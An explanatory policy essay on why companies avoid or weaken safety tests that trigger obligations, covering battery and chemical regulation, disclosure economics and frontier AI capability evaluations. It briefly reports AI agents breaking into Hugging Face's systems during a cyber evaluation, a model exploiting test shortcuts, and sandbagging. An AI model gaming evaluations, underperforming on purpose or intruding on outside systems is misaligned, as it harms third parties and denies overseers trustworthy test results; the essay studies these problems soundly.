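# Incentives to avoid or narrow safety tests whose results trigger obligations

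## When does a safety test create an obligation, and how can it be avoided?

A safety test creates an obligation when a law or a company's own policy requires the company to act on certain results. This gives the company a reason to avoid finding those results. Suppose a manufacturer can run one more fire test on a new home battery before launch. If a cell catches fire, the company must redesign the casing and delay the launch by a year. If it skips the test, it can launch on time, but the battery is just as dangerous as it would have been if the test had revealed the problem.

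Regulators have long dealt with versions of this problem in fields such as chemicals, drinking water, cars and nuclear power, and it has more recently arisen in AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test those models for dangerous abilities, and their own policies and some new laws impose duties that depend on the results. A trigger is the fact that brings such a duty into force. If the trigger depends on a measured quantity, the threshold is the level that sets it off.

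### Results, categories and events

In the battery case the trigger is a test result, and OpenAI faced a trigger of this kind in August 2026. Like other frontier developers, OpenAI has a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. One way for a model to reach the framework's top cybersecurity level, "Critical", is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

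After further testing, OpenAI concluded on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the development and release, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers at first. The model was released on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. OpenAI had a lot to lose, but it ran the test and published the unwelcome result. Companies can therefore act against the incentive, though the delay here was a matter of weeks, while the battery maker faces a year.

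Other duties depend on a product's characteristics, not on test results. A law might cover every battery above a certain capacity. For AI, the usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the European Union's threshold as 10^25 operations, above which a developer must, among other things, notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report incidents. Declining to measure compute would do little to avoid these duties, because a developer already knows roughly how much it has used. A developer might avoid them by training just under the threshold or by disputing how compute is counted.

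*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should serve only as an initial filter for models of potential concern, while capability thresholds can determine when a developer must add safety measures. Under that arrangement, exceeding the compute threshold triggers a duty to test, and the test result triggers the more expensive duty to add safety measures. Developers therefore have more incentive to avoid or narrow the test than to stay below the compute threshold.

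A trigger can also be an event, such as an injury or a theft. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation; no test score triggered the pause. Accidents that harm outsiders tend to become known whether or not the company looks for them, so this kind of trigger is harder to avoid, though a company can be slow to notice an accident or can classify it as minor. Other duties, such as reporting a known hazard, are triggered by knowledge. They arise only once a company has certain information, and testing is one of the main ways to get it.

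### What the company then has to do

Some of these duties are much more burdensome than others. Reporting a result takes little work, although a regulator who reads the report may order something more demanding. Adding safeguards takes longer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level. For a model at the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

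The most burdensome obligations are to restrict a model's use or to stop its deployment or development. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and it requires Meta to stop development if the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that all twelve include deployment safeguards, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

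The companies that made these promises can also change them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, now that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

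### Skipping, narrowing and redefining

Test avoidance means skipping, narrowing or redefining a test so that an unwelcome result does not appear or does not count.

A company skips a test when it never runs it, or runs it only after making the decision that the result should have governed. For example, the battery maker might schedule its fire test for the spring after the launch.

A company narrows a test when it runs a version that is less likely to find the danger, as when the battery maker tests factory-fresh cells, half charged, in a cool room. This lowers the test's detection power, the probability that it reveals a danger that exists. The company can lower it through its choice of units, test conditions, product version, effort and number of runs. The number of runs alone can decide the outcome. If a fault appears with probability *p* in each independent run, then *n* runs reveal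 it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault that appears in one run in twenty, a single run has a 5% chance of catching it, twenty runs have a 64% chance, and it takes about sixty to reach 95%.

In redefinition, a company runs the test and accepts the measurements but argues that no duty follows. It may say that the battery pack is a component and so falls outside the rule, that the trial was an engineering exercise rather than a safety test, or that the casing scorched but did not burn. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes disputed AI cases that look similar, in which Google relied on an earlier model's evaluations for an updated one and xAI held that an honesty threshold did not apply to a coding model.

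AI test results are unusually easy to dispute. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht notes that many can be read in sharply different ways, and the typical example is a finding that "a model does x under conditions y". People already worried about x take the result as confirmation, while others point to y and object that the testers told the model to misbehave. Part of the problem is that a single alarming demonstration rarely establishes both capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it is likely to do). Leicht expects such disputes to make it harder to agree on concrete thresholds.

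### How AI evaluations work, and why effort matters so much

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To test for hacking ability, evaluators might build a practice network with weaknesses in it, give the model a goal and some tools, let it work through many steps, and check how far it got. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has such an exercise, called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

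The score depends on both the model and the setup evaluators put around it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this setup the harness, which includes the prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. With a harness that keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed ones, a model may finish a task that it never completes with a simpler harness. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompting, better tools, further training or a larger budget to work with. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than differences between versions of the model.

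The budget is the easiest of these to quantify. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of text, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the leading models could complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

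A framework might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 8 hours. The company that tests with the small budget would then score well below the threshold, and the company with the large budget would score far above it. Both could publish their methods and scores in full, and the first could say, perhaps sincerely, that it chose the small budget to save money.

Larger budgets matter less on some tests. On HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, the scores of every model AISI examined levelled off within the usual budget. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, among other fields. Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. An unchanged test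 whose budget was adequate for last year's model may therefore understate the abilities of this year's model by a larger margin.

Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses the test tasks scores badly on them, even though a user may later find a prompt that gets around the refusal. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for evaluating a version that rarely refuses. Actual practice was less consistent, at least as of early 2025. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) criticizes companies and outside evaluators for often testing a model either before or after adding safeguards, and rarely both. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in the 2025 comparison included an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

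*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A model that fails a test may still have the ability and show it with a different harness or a larger budget. Weak testing therefore errs toward understating a model's abilities, which suits a company with a launch date. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) raises the possibility that companies have an incentive to make their evaluations insufficiently rigorous for this reason.

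Scores can also come out too high, however. METR at first put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours and then, after discarding runs in which the model had exploited shortcuts in the test, at about 6. So a tester who marks a result down is sometimes just correcting it. (A model that underperforms on its own account, which researchers call sandbagging, is a different problem from a company that tests weakly.)

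### Fraud and ordinary thrift

Test avoidance differs from falsifying a result because every sentence of the test report can be true. If a cell catches fire and the battery maker writes that it did not, that is fraud, and the law has familiar ways of dealing with it.

It is harder to distinguish avoiding a test from reasonably deciding not to run one. Testing takes money and expert time, and no company can test everything. If the battery maker changes only the colour of a label, it shouldn't need another fire test. AI companies also have rules for deciding when new tests are needed. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a new comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in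 fine-tuning and elicitation. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that a model is below a dangerous threshold if it does worse on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have already placed definitively below that threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more on judgment. Google reassesses a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. If a model reaches one, Google's response may include moving the threshold, provided it judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level is still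 distant.

Each of these provisions has a reasonable purpose. For example, a warning that triggers far too early needs adjusting. But a company could also use them to avoid a result, and the provisions that rely on judgment would give it more room to do so than a fixed multiple or a calendar date. A company that skips a test is avoiding the result, rather than saving resources, if it would have run the test had a bad result triggered no obligations. Outsiders can seldom observe this directly, but they can sometimes find out whether the company set its rule before it had any hint of the result, and whether the tests it dropped were the least or the most likely to find a danger.

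## When does it pay a company not to look?

A company saves money by skipping a safety test when complying with the duty that a bad result triggers would cost more than the penalty it can expect if the danger comes to light later.

Suppose the battery has a dangerous fault with probability *p*. A test costs *k* and has detection power *d*. A positive result triggers a duty, here to redesign the casing and delay the launch, which costs the company *C* and removes the danger. If the fault goes undetected, there is a probability *q* that investigators later trace the harm to the company, which then pays a penalty *L*. The penalty stands for everything the company loses at that point, including damages, fines and customers. If the company tests, its expected cost is

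*k* + *pdC* + *p*(1 − *d*)*qL*

The company pays for the test whatever happens. It pays for the duty only if there is a fault and the test finds it, and it risks the penalty only if there is a fault and the test misses it. If the company doesn't test, its expected cost is just *pqL*. Testing therefore costs the company more than not testing by

*k* + *pd*(*C* − *qL*)

A stronger test (a higher *d*) saves the company money only if *C* is less than *qL*. If *C* is greater, each fault the test catches replaces an expected penalty of *qL* with a larger, certain bill of *C*, so the company would rather not test even if testing were free.

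In an invented example, let *p* be 0.2, *q* 0.1, *k* 1, *C* 100 and *L* 400, with all amounts in millions of dollars, and suppose a faulty battery does 600 of harm to the public. Not testing costs the company an expected 0.2 × 0.1 × 400 = 8. A full test, which always finds the fault, costs it an expected 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21, so the company saves 13 by not testing. Society's expected loss is 0.2 × 600 = 120 without the test and 21 with it, for testing and redesign, so not testing leaves society 99 worse off.

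### Changing one number at a time

The table shows the company's expected cost under several possible responses by a regulator if the company runs no test, a weak test that finds the fault one time in ten, or the full test.

| | No test | Weak test (*d* = 0.1) | Full test (*d* = 1) | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 10.2 | 21 | No test |
| Fine of 14 for not testing | 22 | 10.2 | 21 | Weak test |
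| Duty imposed on untested products | 100 | 10.2 | 21 | Weak test |
| *q* raised to 0.3 | 24 | 24.6 | 21 | Full test |
| *C* cut to 30 | 8 | 8.8 | 7 | Full test |

A fine of 14 makes skipping more expensive than the full test. But if a weak test satisfies the rule, the company will run that one instead, at a cost of 10.2, and society's expected loss will fall only from 120 to 111. A fine of 3 would have been enough to make the company run the weak test, and no larger fine for skipping would make it run a stronger one.

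Imposing the duty on every untested battery still gives companies a reason to choose weak tests. Under this rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless testing shows that the danger is absent. Not testing now costs a company 100, so every company tests. But each picks the weakest test that the regulator will accept, because a clean result from that test is enough to lift the duty. How demanding the accepted test is therefore matters more than how much it costs not to test.

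The other two changes affect how *C* compares with *qL*. If better accident investigation raises *q* to 0.3, the expected penalty for a hidden fault is 120, more than the 100 for the redesign. The full test is then the cheapest option and the weak test the most expensive, because it catches too few faults to recover its cost. If the duty costs 30 instead of 100, the full test is again the cheapest, though only by 1, and it breaks even when the duty costs 35. The Astra case, in which the delay was short, partly fits this pattern.

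Raising the penalty alone is harder. With *q* still at 0.1, *L* would have to exceed 1,050 before the full test became the cheapest option, but the harm is only 600. A company that had to pay for all the harm whenever investigators caught it would still skip the test, because they catch it only one time in ten. Many companies also could not pay 1,050.

In the starting case, the more likely a fault is, the more the company saves by not testing. The full test costs it 1 + 60*p* more than not testing, where *p* is the probability of a fault. That difference is 13 if *p* is 0.2 and 31 if *p* is 0.5. A higher *p* makes testing more attractive only if *C* is below *qL*.

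### What the model assumes

The formula leaves out several things that would change the numbers, and sometimes the choice.

- It has no false positives. If the full test wrongly flagged 5% of safe batteries, it would cost the company another 4. With *q* at 0.3 that takes it from 21 to 25, just above the 24 for not testing, so the company would go back to skipping even though society still gains a great deal from the test.
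- A weak test costs as much as a full one. Thorough tests usually cost more, which is a further reason to choose a weak one.
- The penalty is the same whether or not the company tested. Suppose instead that a clean result halved it, because the company could show it had taken some care. The weak test would then cost 6.6 against 8 for no test, and the company would run it without any legal requirement, as a kind of insurance. (Some legal rules go further and make liability depend on what the company knew.)
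- The company does its duty once it has a bad result, and doing so removes the danger completely.
- The company knows all these numbers and minimizes its expected cost. Managers who fear a ruinous lawsuit would test more than the formula implies, and managers who expect to have left by then would test less.

The formula also leaves out any reward the company gets for a good result. This is a large omission, because a battery that has passed a demanding fire test may sell for more.

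### Why silence does not always give a company away

If a good test result helps sell batteries, buyers may assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing, and silence would then not protect it. Economists call the full version of this argument unravelling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to illustrate why a seller would disclose what it knows. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. Buyers who hear nothing conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller, even a monopolist, can therefore do no better than state the true number.

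With many firms, unravelling proceeds from the top down. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, assumes that quality is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, here 0 and 1. If no firm discloses, buyers pay for average quality, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Once those firms disclose, the average among the silent firms drops to 0.25, so the firms above 0.25 disclose too. This continues until buyers can infer that a silent firm has the lowest quality.

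This depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. Milgrom points out that the proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can rarely verify that statement when a company makes it about safety tests. A company that has published no fire test may have run one and hidden the result, or never run one.

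Golding considers a market where tests are sometimes inconclusive and buyers cannot tell an inconclusive test from a bad result. A firm with a bad result can then say its quality is unknown, and it can always claim that it never ran the test. Firms disclose only if their quality is above a cut-off, which equals the average quality of all silent firms, including those that really have no result. Solving Golding's equation for risk-neutral buyers shows that if a quarter of firms have no result, the worst third of the others stay silent. Even if only one firm in a hundred has no result, roughly the worst 9% of the others can still stay silent.

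Buyers in this model pay less for products of unknown quality, so on average they are not fooled. But they cannot tell which of these products are bad, and the bad ones stay on sale at the same price as the rest. Golding suggests that buyers could track over time whether a firm's products of unknown quality turn out worse than they should. That might work for a dealer who sells hundreds of used cars, but much less well for a company that launches one new product a year.

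Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind unravelling, including that disclosure costs nothing, that quality has a single well-defined dimension, and that buyers draw rational conclusions from silence. They note that restaurants have usually not disclosed their hygiene reports until regulation required it. With safety tests, the people at risk may also not be the buyers. For example, a battery fire can burn down the house of a neighbour who had no chance to draw a conclusion from the maker's silence.

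Even where buyers reward a pass, the seller may choose an easy test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who choose a test in private and reveal which one they took only if they publish the result. Any test may fail to produce a verifiable result, so here too buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or has none to show. These sellers prefer accurate and reliable tests, because an accurate pass is more convincing, but among simple pass/fail tests they choose ones with too low a pass mark. A regulator could make prices reflect quality better by setting a minimum standard that fails products that would otherwise only just pass. Wanting to impress buyers thus gives a seller some reason to avoid an uninformative test, but such a test is ideal for the battery maker in the cost model, which only needs to avoid a positive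 result.

### If companies must publish what they find

Requiring companies to disclose all their results, the obvious response to silence, may lead them to limit what they investigate. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that restricts its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines this trade-off in a model with many firms, each selling a different product. A firm doesn't know at first how much harm its product will do, but it can pay for a test to find out. The price of the test differs between firms. Buyers know how harm is distributed across products but cannot see whether a particular firm has tested. The analysis starts with the case where firms are not liable for any harm.

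Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish the result, so silence means that it has not tested, and buyers assume the average level of harm. A test still has some value to the firm, which can set a better price once it and its buyers know the true harm. That value is *E*[π(*h*)] − π(*E*[*h*]), where *h* is the harm and π(*h*) is the firm's profit when buyers believe the harm is *h*. It is positive, but usually less than the test's value to society, because buyers keep part of the benefit. The firm gets exactly half of the benefit if demand is linear, and too few firms test as a result of this gap.

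Under voluntary disclosure, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers know this, so they expect above-average harm from a silent firm. They don't expect the worst, because some silent firms have not tested. This benefits firms hiding bad results, since buyers can't distinguish them from firms that haven't tested.

A test is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, for two reasons. The firm can keep a bad result quiet, and a firm that doesn't test does worse than it would under mandatory disclosure because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result. More firms therefore test when disclosure is voluntary. But mandatory disclosure reveals everything that tested firms know and spares untested firms undeserved suspicion.

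Either rule can be better for welfare, depending on the numbers, and Polinsky and Shavell give an example of each. In both examples, nine in ten buyers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7, before subtracting the harm, which is either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half.

In one example, 80% of products have the lower harm. The firms with cheap tests run them under either rule, so voluntary disclosure produces no extra testing. It only lets firms hide the higher harm, 6, and people who value the product at 5 keep buying it. Average welfare per product is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure.

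In the other example, only 25% of products have the lower harm. A test is then worth 0.175 to a firm that must publish the result and 0.218 to a firm that may withhold it. The cheap test costs 0.2, which falls between the two, so a duty to disclose stops all testing. Welfare is 0.15 under mandatory disclosure and 0.163 under voluntary disclosure.

The second example is the important one for test avoidance because in it a duty to publish is enough to end testing, even without any redesign or delay. Lifting the duty brings only a small gain, which comes entirely from firms that find their products are relatively safe. They say so and more people buy the products, while firms with dangerous products stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that firms cannot improve a product after testing it. If firms could, and quietly fixed the problems they found, private testing would be worth more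 than the example suggests. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple general condition for when each rule is better.

### Liability and required tests

Polinsky and Shavell then add liability to their model. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care in making the product than the law requires. Firms therefore take the required care and never have to pay, so the comparison between the disclosure rules does not change.

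Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, no matter how careful it was. Buyers have no reason to care about the risk because they know they will be fully compensated, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent. Firms still have a reason to test, because they need to know their future liability to set the right price. Whether the test result is good or bad, the price then reflects the risk and affects how much people buy.

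In the battery model, strict liability of this kind means setting *q* to 1 and *L* to 600. Not testing would then cost the company 120 and the full test 21, so it would test. But this result depends on the company paying every time. If victims cannot prove which product harmed them, or if the company goes bankrupt first, *qL* falls below the harm and the incentive to avoid the test can return. Polinsky and Shavell add that if buyers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, a strictly liable firm will want to disclose even bad news, because careful customers save it money.

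They also remark that if the state could regulate testing perfectly, it could require both the test and the publication of its result, and a duty to publish would no longer discourage testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this well, and the American rules they cite are rather narrow. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame of a given intensity for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and need not test whether the smoke is toxic. In the battery model, the state can fix *d* for the faults it has thought of, but the company still chooses *d* for other faults.

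Mandatory disclosure has little effect unless the state can discover, at least some of the time, that a firm has run a test. Otherwise, a firm with a bad result could claim it never ran the test. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can discover this, but also that a private auditor could not certify that a firm has *not* tested. They admit that these assumptions are in some tension, and justify them by pointing out that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

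### Would less testing be a bad thing?

Earlier models disagree about how far a disclosure duty reduces testing, and about whether the reduction does any harm.

*How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) summarizes the result of Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) this way: under voluntary disclosure, the only equilibrium has the seller testing and publishing everything, while under mandatory disclosure the seller does not test at all. Unlike Polinsky and Shavell, Matthews and Postlewaite assume that testing is free. A seller who can also hide the result has no reason not to test. Buyers know this, so they take silence as a sign of a bad result, and unravelling works after all. If testing costs money, and costs some firms more than others, buyers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never tested. This extreme result is therefore a poor guide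 to expensive safety tests, but it does separate the effect of the disclosure duty from the effect of testing costs.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, agrees that sellers acquire more information under voluntary disclosure, but concludes that they acquire too much. A homeowner might pay a surveyor mainly in the hope of a good report that raises the price, knowing that a bad one can go in a drawer. Some of these surveys cost more than the information is worth to anyone. For sellers, Shavell finds mandatory disclosure socially desirable, so the drop in testing is a benefit. (For buyers, the freedom to keep silent may be necessary, since a company that had to tell a landowner about the minerals under a field would have less reason to look for them.)

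Shavell's model and Polinsky and Shavell's reach different conclusions largely because they differ on who benefits from a test. In Shavell's model the seller has all the bargaining power and captures the full value of what the survey reveals, so under mandatory disclosure it orders a survey exactly when one is worth having. Polinsky and Shavell's firms capture only part of the value, so they test too little. Safety tests seem closer to the second case, often with the company capturing a much smaller share. In the battery example, the test prevents an expected 120 of harm to the public and saves the company at most 8.

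Shavell also assumes that before any survey the seller knows no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop this assumption. In their example, a seller who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that there is water beneath it which may damage the foundations. A surveyor could find out, and if there is water, someone could repair the damage and prevent more. The houses that most need a survey are those whose owners are most suspicious. But under mandatory disclosure these owners do not order one, because without a report buyers cannot tell their house from any other unsurveyed house. Owners who are fairly confident that there is no water do order surveys, to set their houses apart, although a survey is least useful for those houses.

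In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, voluntary disclosure leads to more surveys, but sellers hide the bad reports, so the buyer never learns that the foundations need work. Voluntary disclosure can work better if the seller is able to make the repairs before the sale, or if a buyer who hears nothing becomes suspicious enough to repair the house anyway. Bar-Gill and Porat also consider requiring disclosure only after the parties sign the contract. Sellers then investigate more than under ordinary mandatory disclosure, and buyers still get the bad reports and can act on them.

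## Why does the law often reward not knowing?

In the cost model, investigators are equally likely to trace harm from a hidden fault to the company whether or not the company has tested the product. That is a poor assumption for a product that causes cancer decades after exposure, because victims usually need scientific research to win in court, and the manufacturer largely controls whether anyone does it.

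Suppose a company has sold a solvent for years and wonders whether it causes cancer. If it does and nobody has studied it, victims have a 2% chance of winning $400 million (the numbers are again invented). If the company's own study has shown the danger, that chance rises to 50%. Such a study therefore raises the company's expected liability from $8 million to $200 million. Withdrawing the solvent would protect future users but would not undo past exposures.

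### Proving that a chemical caused an illness

The legal scholar Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American injury law gives manufacturers a reason not to study the hazards of their products. Victims must show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused their illness. All courts require some research showing that the product can cause that kind of illness, and some insist on epidemiology, the study of disease in groups of people. Few victims can pay for such research, and by 1987 the government had run animal cancer tests on only 308 substances. The manufacturer knows the product best and can spread the cost of research across its customers. But if its study finds a hazard, victims can use the study against it in court as evidence they would otherwise lack.

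Thorough testing doesn't reliably protect the company either. Some states give a complete defence to a manufacturer whose research was "state of the art", but others don't, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short of that standard, the company loses the defence and the plaintiffs can still use its bad results. The research is also expensive. Testing one chemical for cancer cost 2 to 4 million dollars in the mid-1990s.

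Wagner accepts that science cannot answer some questions about toxicity. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones. Other questions remain open only because nobody ran an affordable test. Wagner objects that courts make victims bear the consequences in both cases.

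The argument is strongest for common diseases that take years to appear. Victims can much more easily trace a battery burn, or a rare disease that only one substance causes, to its cause. Juries also sometimes punish a company for poor testing. In *Havner*, a case about the pregnancy drug Bendectin, the jury awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages despite weak evidence that the drug had caused the harm. The jurors had spent more time on the manufacturer's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. The judge later halved the punitive damages. Wagner suspects that juries in such cases bend the causation rule because the company's failure to test left the victim without proof. So not testing still carries some risk for a company, but these verdicts come from a few heavily litigated products.

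### How many chemicals had no research behind them?

Wagner writes in the introduction that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of chemicals in commerce. The figure is based on a 1984 National Research Council study, which estimated that about 80% of 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals had no toxicity information. Wagner considered the study still largely up to date in 1997.

The differences between types of product in that study are more useful for understanding incentives than the headline figure. There was no toxicity information for 25% of drugs and their ingredients and 38% of pesticides, many of which needed approval before sale. For ordinary industrial chemicals, the share was between 76% and 82%. Companies had tested the industrial chemicals they made in large quantities no more often than the rest, although making more of a chemical often means that more people are exposed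 to it. This pattern fits the view that companies test mainly when the law makes them, but it isn't conclusive, because makers of drugs and pesticides need biological data anyway to know whether their products work.

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked at the roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in volumes above a million pounds a year. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) reports that EPA found no public toxicity information for nearly half of them and a full set of basic data for only 7%. The chemical industry's trade association reported full basic data for 47% of the chemicals it studied. Part of this difference may be due to unpublished studies, which would mean that companies had some of the missing data but kept it private.

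Voluntary programmes later filled some of the gaps, but Lin still found large ones in 2010, especially among the 80,000 or so chemicals made in smaller volumes. *The Data Gap*, an article on toxic injury law, says that thousands of substances in use remain unstudied. The percentages above all describe what companies did before the 2016 reform of American chemicals law.

### Duties that begin with knowledge

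That law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, includes a knowledge-based duty. Under section 8(e), a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk. The duty covers all chemicals and applies even without a request from EPA, but it does not require the company to look for such information.

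If a company commissions a study of its solvent in rats, finds tumours and reports them, EPA may demand further tests or start proceedings to restrict the solvent. A competitor that sells the same solvent but runs no study has nothing to report. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) describes the same incentive in environmental law generally. Polluters rarely have to find out what their emissions do to health or ecosystems, and those who volunteer bad news can expect fines and restrictions. Wagner adds that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money on discrediting public research that points to harm.

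The rules for new chemicals had the same gap. Before starting production, a company had to send EPA a notice with any test data it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. According to Lin, only 15% of these notices contained health and safety test data. For the rest, EPA relied heavily on models that compared the new chemical with others of similar molecular structure, and it admitted that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy.

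Many companies do report hazards once they know about them. By the mid-2000s, EPA had received over 15,000 notices under section 8(e). But the notices don't measure how often companies decided against a study because a bad result would have gone to EPA, which is the effect the disclosure models predict.

### Ordering tests before and after 2016

A regulator that can order tests could in principle make up for a company's reluctance to run them. Before 2016, EPA had to issue a formal rule to order tests, and the rule had to rest on one of two findings. The first was that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", but EPA often lacked the test data needed to support this finding. The second was that companies would produce the chemical in substantial quantities and that substantial human exposure or release into the environment would follow.

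EPA could avoid the circularity by relying on the exposure finding, so lack of evidence about risk was only part of the problem. With either finding, EPA had to complete a rulemaking that could take two to ten years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lin reports that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 chemicals since 1979, although it knew of about 62,000 on the market when it began.

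The 2016 amendments let EPA require tests by order. EPA can still base an order on a possible unreasonable risk, but it can also issue one because it needs the data to review a new chemical or carry out a risk evaluation. In those cases, it no longer needs evidence of danger before requiring tests.

EPA has made little use of this power. It had expected to issue about 14 orders a year between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, but issued none in 2025. In 2021 it chose 24 PFAS, a family of fluorine-based chemicals, for a first phase of testing, but it has issued orders for only a handful. Another law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, reports in its *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) that EPA has issued no new order of any kind since October 2024. Five chemicals that EPA designated as high priorities in December 2024 might get orders eventually. But Beveridge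 & Diamond thinks this unlikely until companies have submitted the studies they already hold, which are now due by 2027.

EPA says that preparing a test order is complex and resource-intensive, and companies can challenge the order in court. A 2024 ruling set the standard of evidence that EPA must meet, and the first known lawsuit over a test order since then was on hold in July 2026, as Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026) notes. If EPA were almost certain to order a study, a company that skipped it would gain only some delay, but at the current rate most companies can expect no order at all.

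### No data, no market

In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner proposed that companies produce a standard set of safety data. If regulators could not devise a standard set, they would presume a chemical harmful until its maker supplied enough evidence to the contrary. By 2006, the European Union had adopted something close to this in its chemicals law, REACH, often summed up as "no data, no market".

According to Lin, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it, with a dossier on its properties, its uses and how to use it safely. Exceptions include some natural substances and chemicals that other laws cover. Above ten tonnes, the company must also assess the hazards to health and the environment, including whether the chemical persists in nature or builds up in living things. The law also applied to chemicals already on the market, with registration phased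 in over eleven years.

The company that never studied its solvent would have nothing to report under section 8(e), but under REACH it could not legally sell the solvent in quantity without a dossier. The dossier requirement depends on tonnage, which a company has to know to run its business. The company could avoid the requirement by staying under one tonne, but it would have to give up most of its sales.

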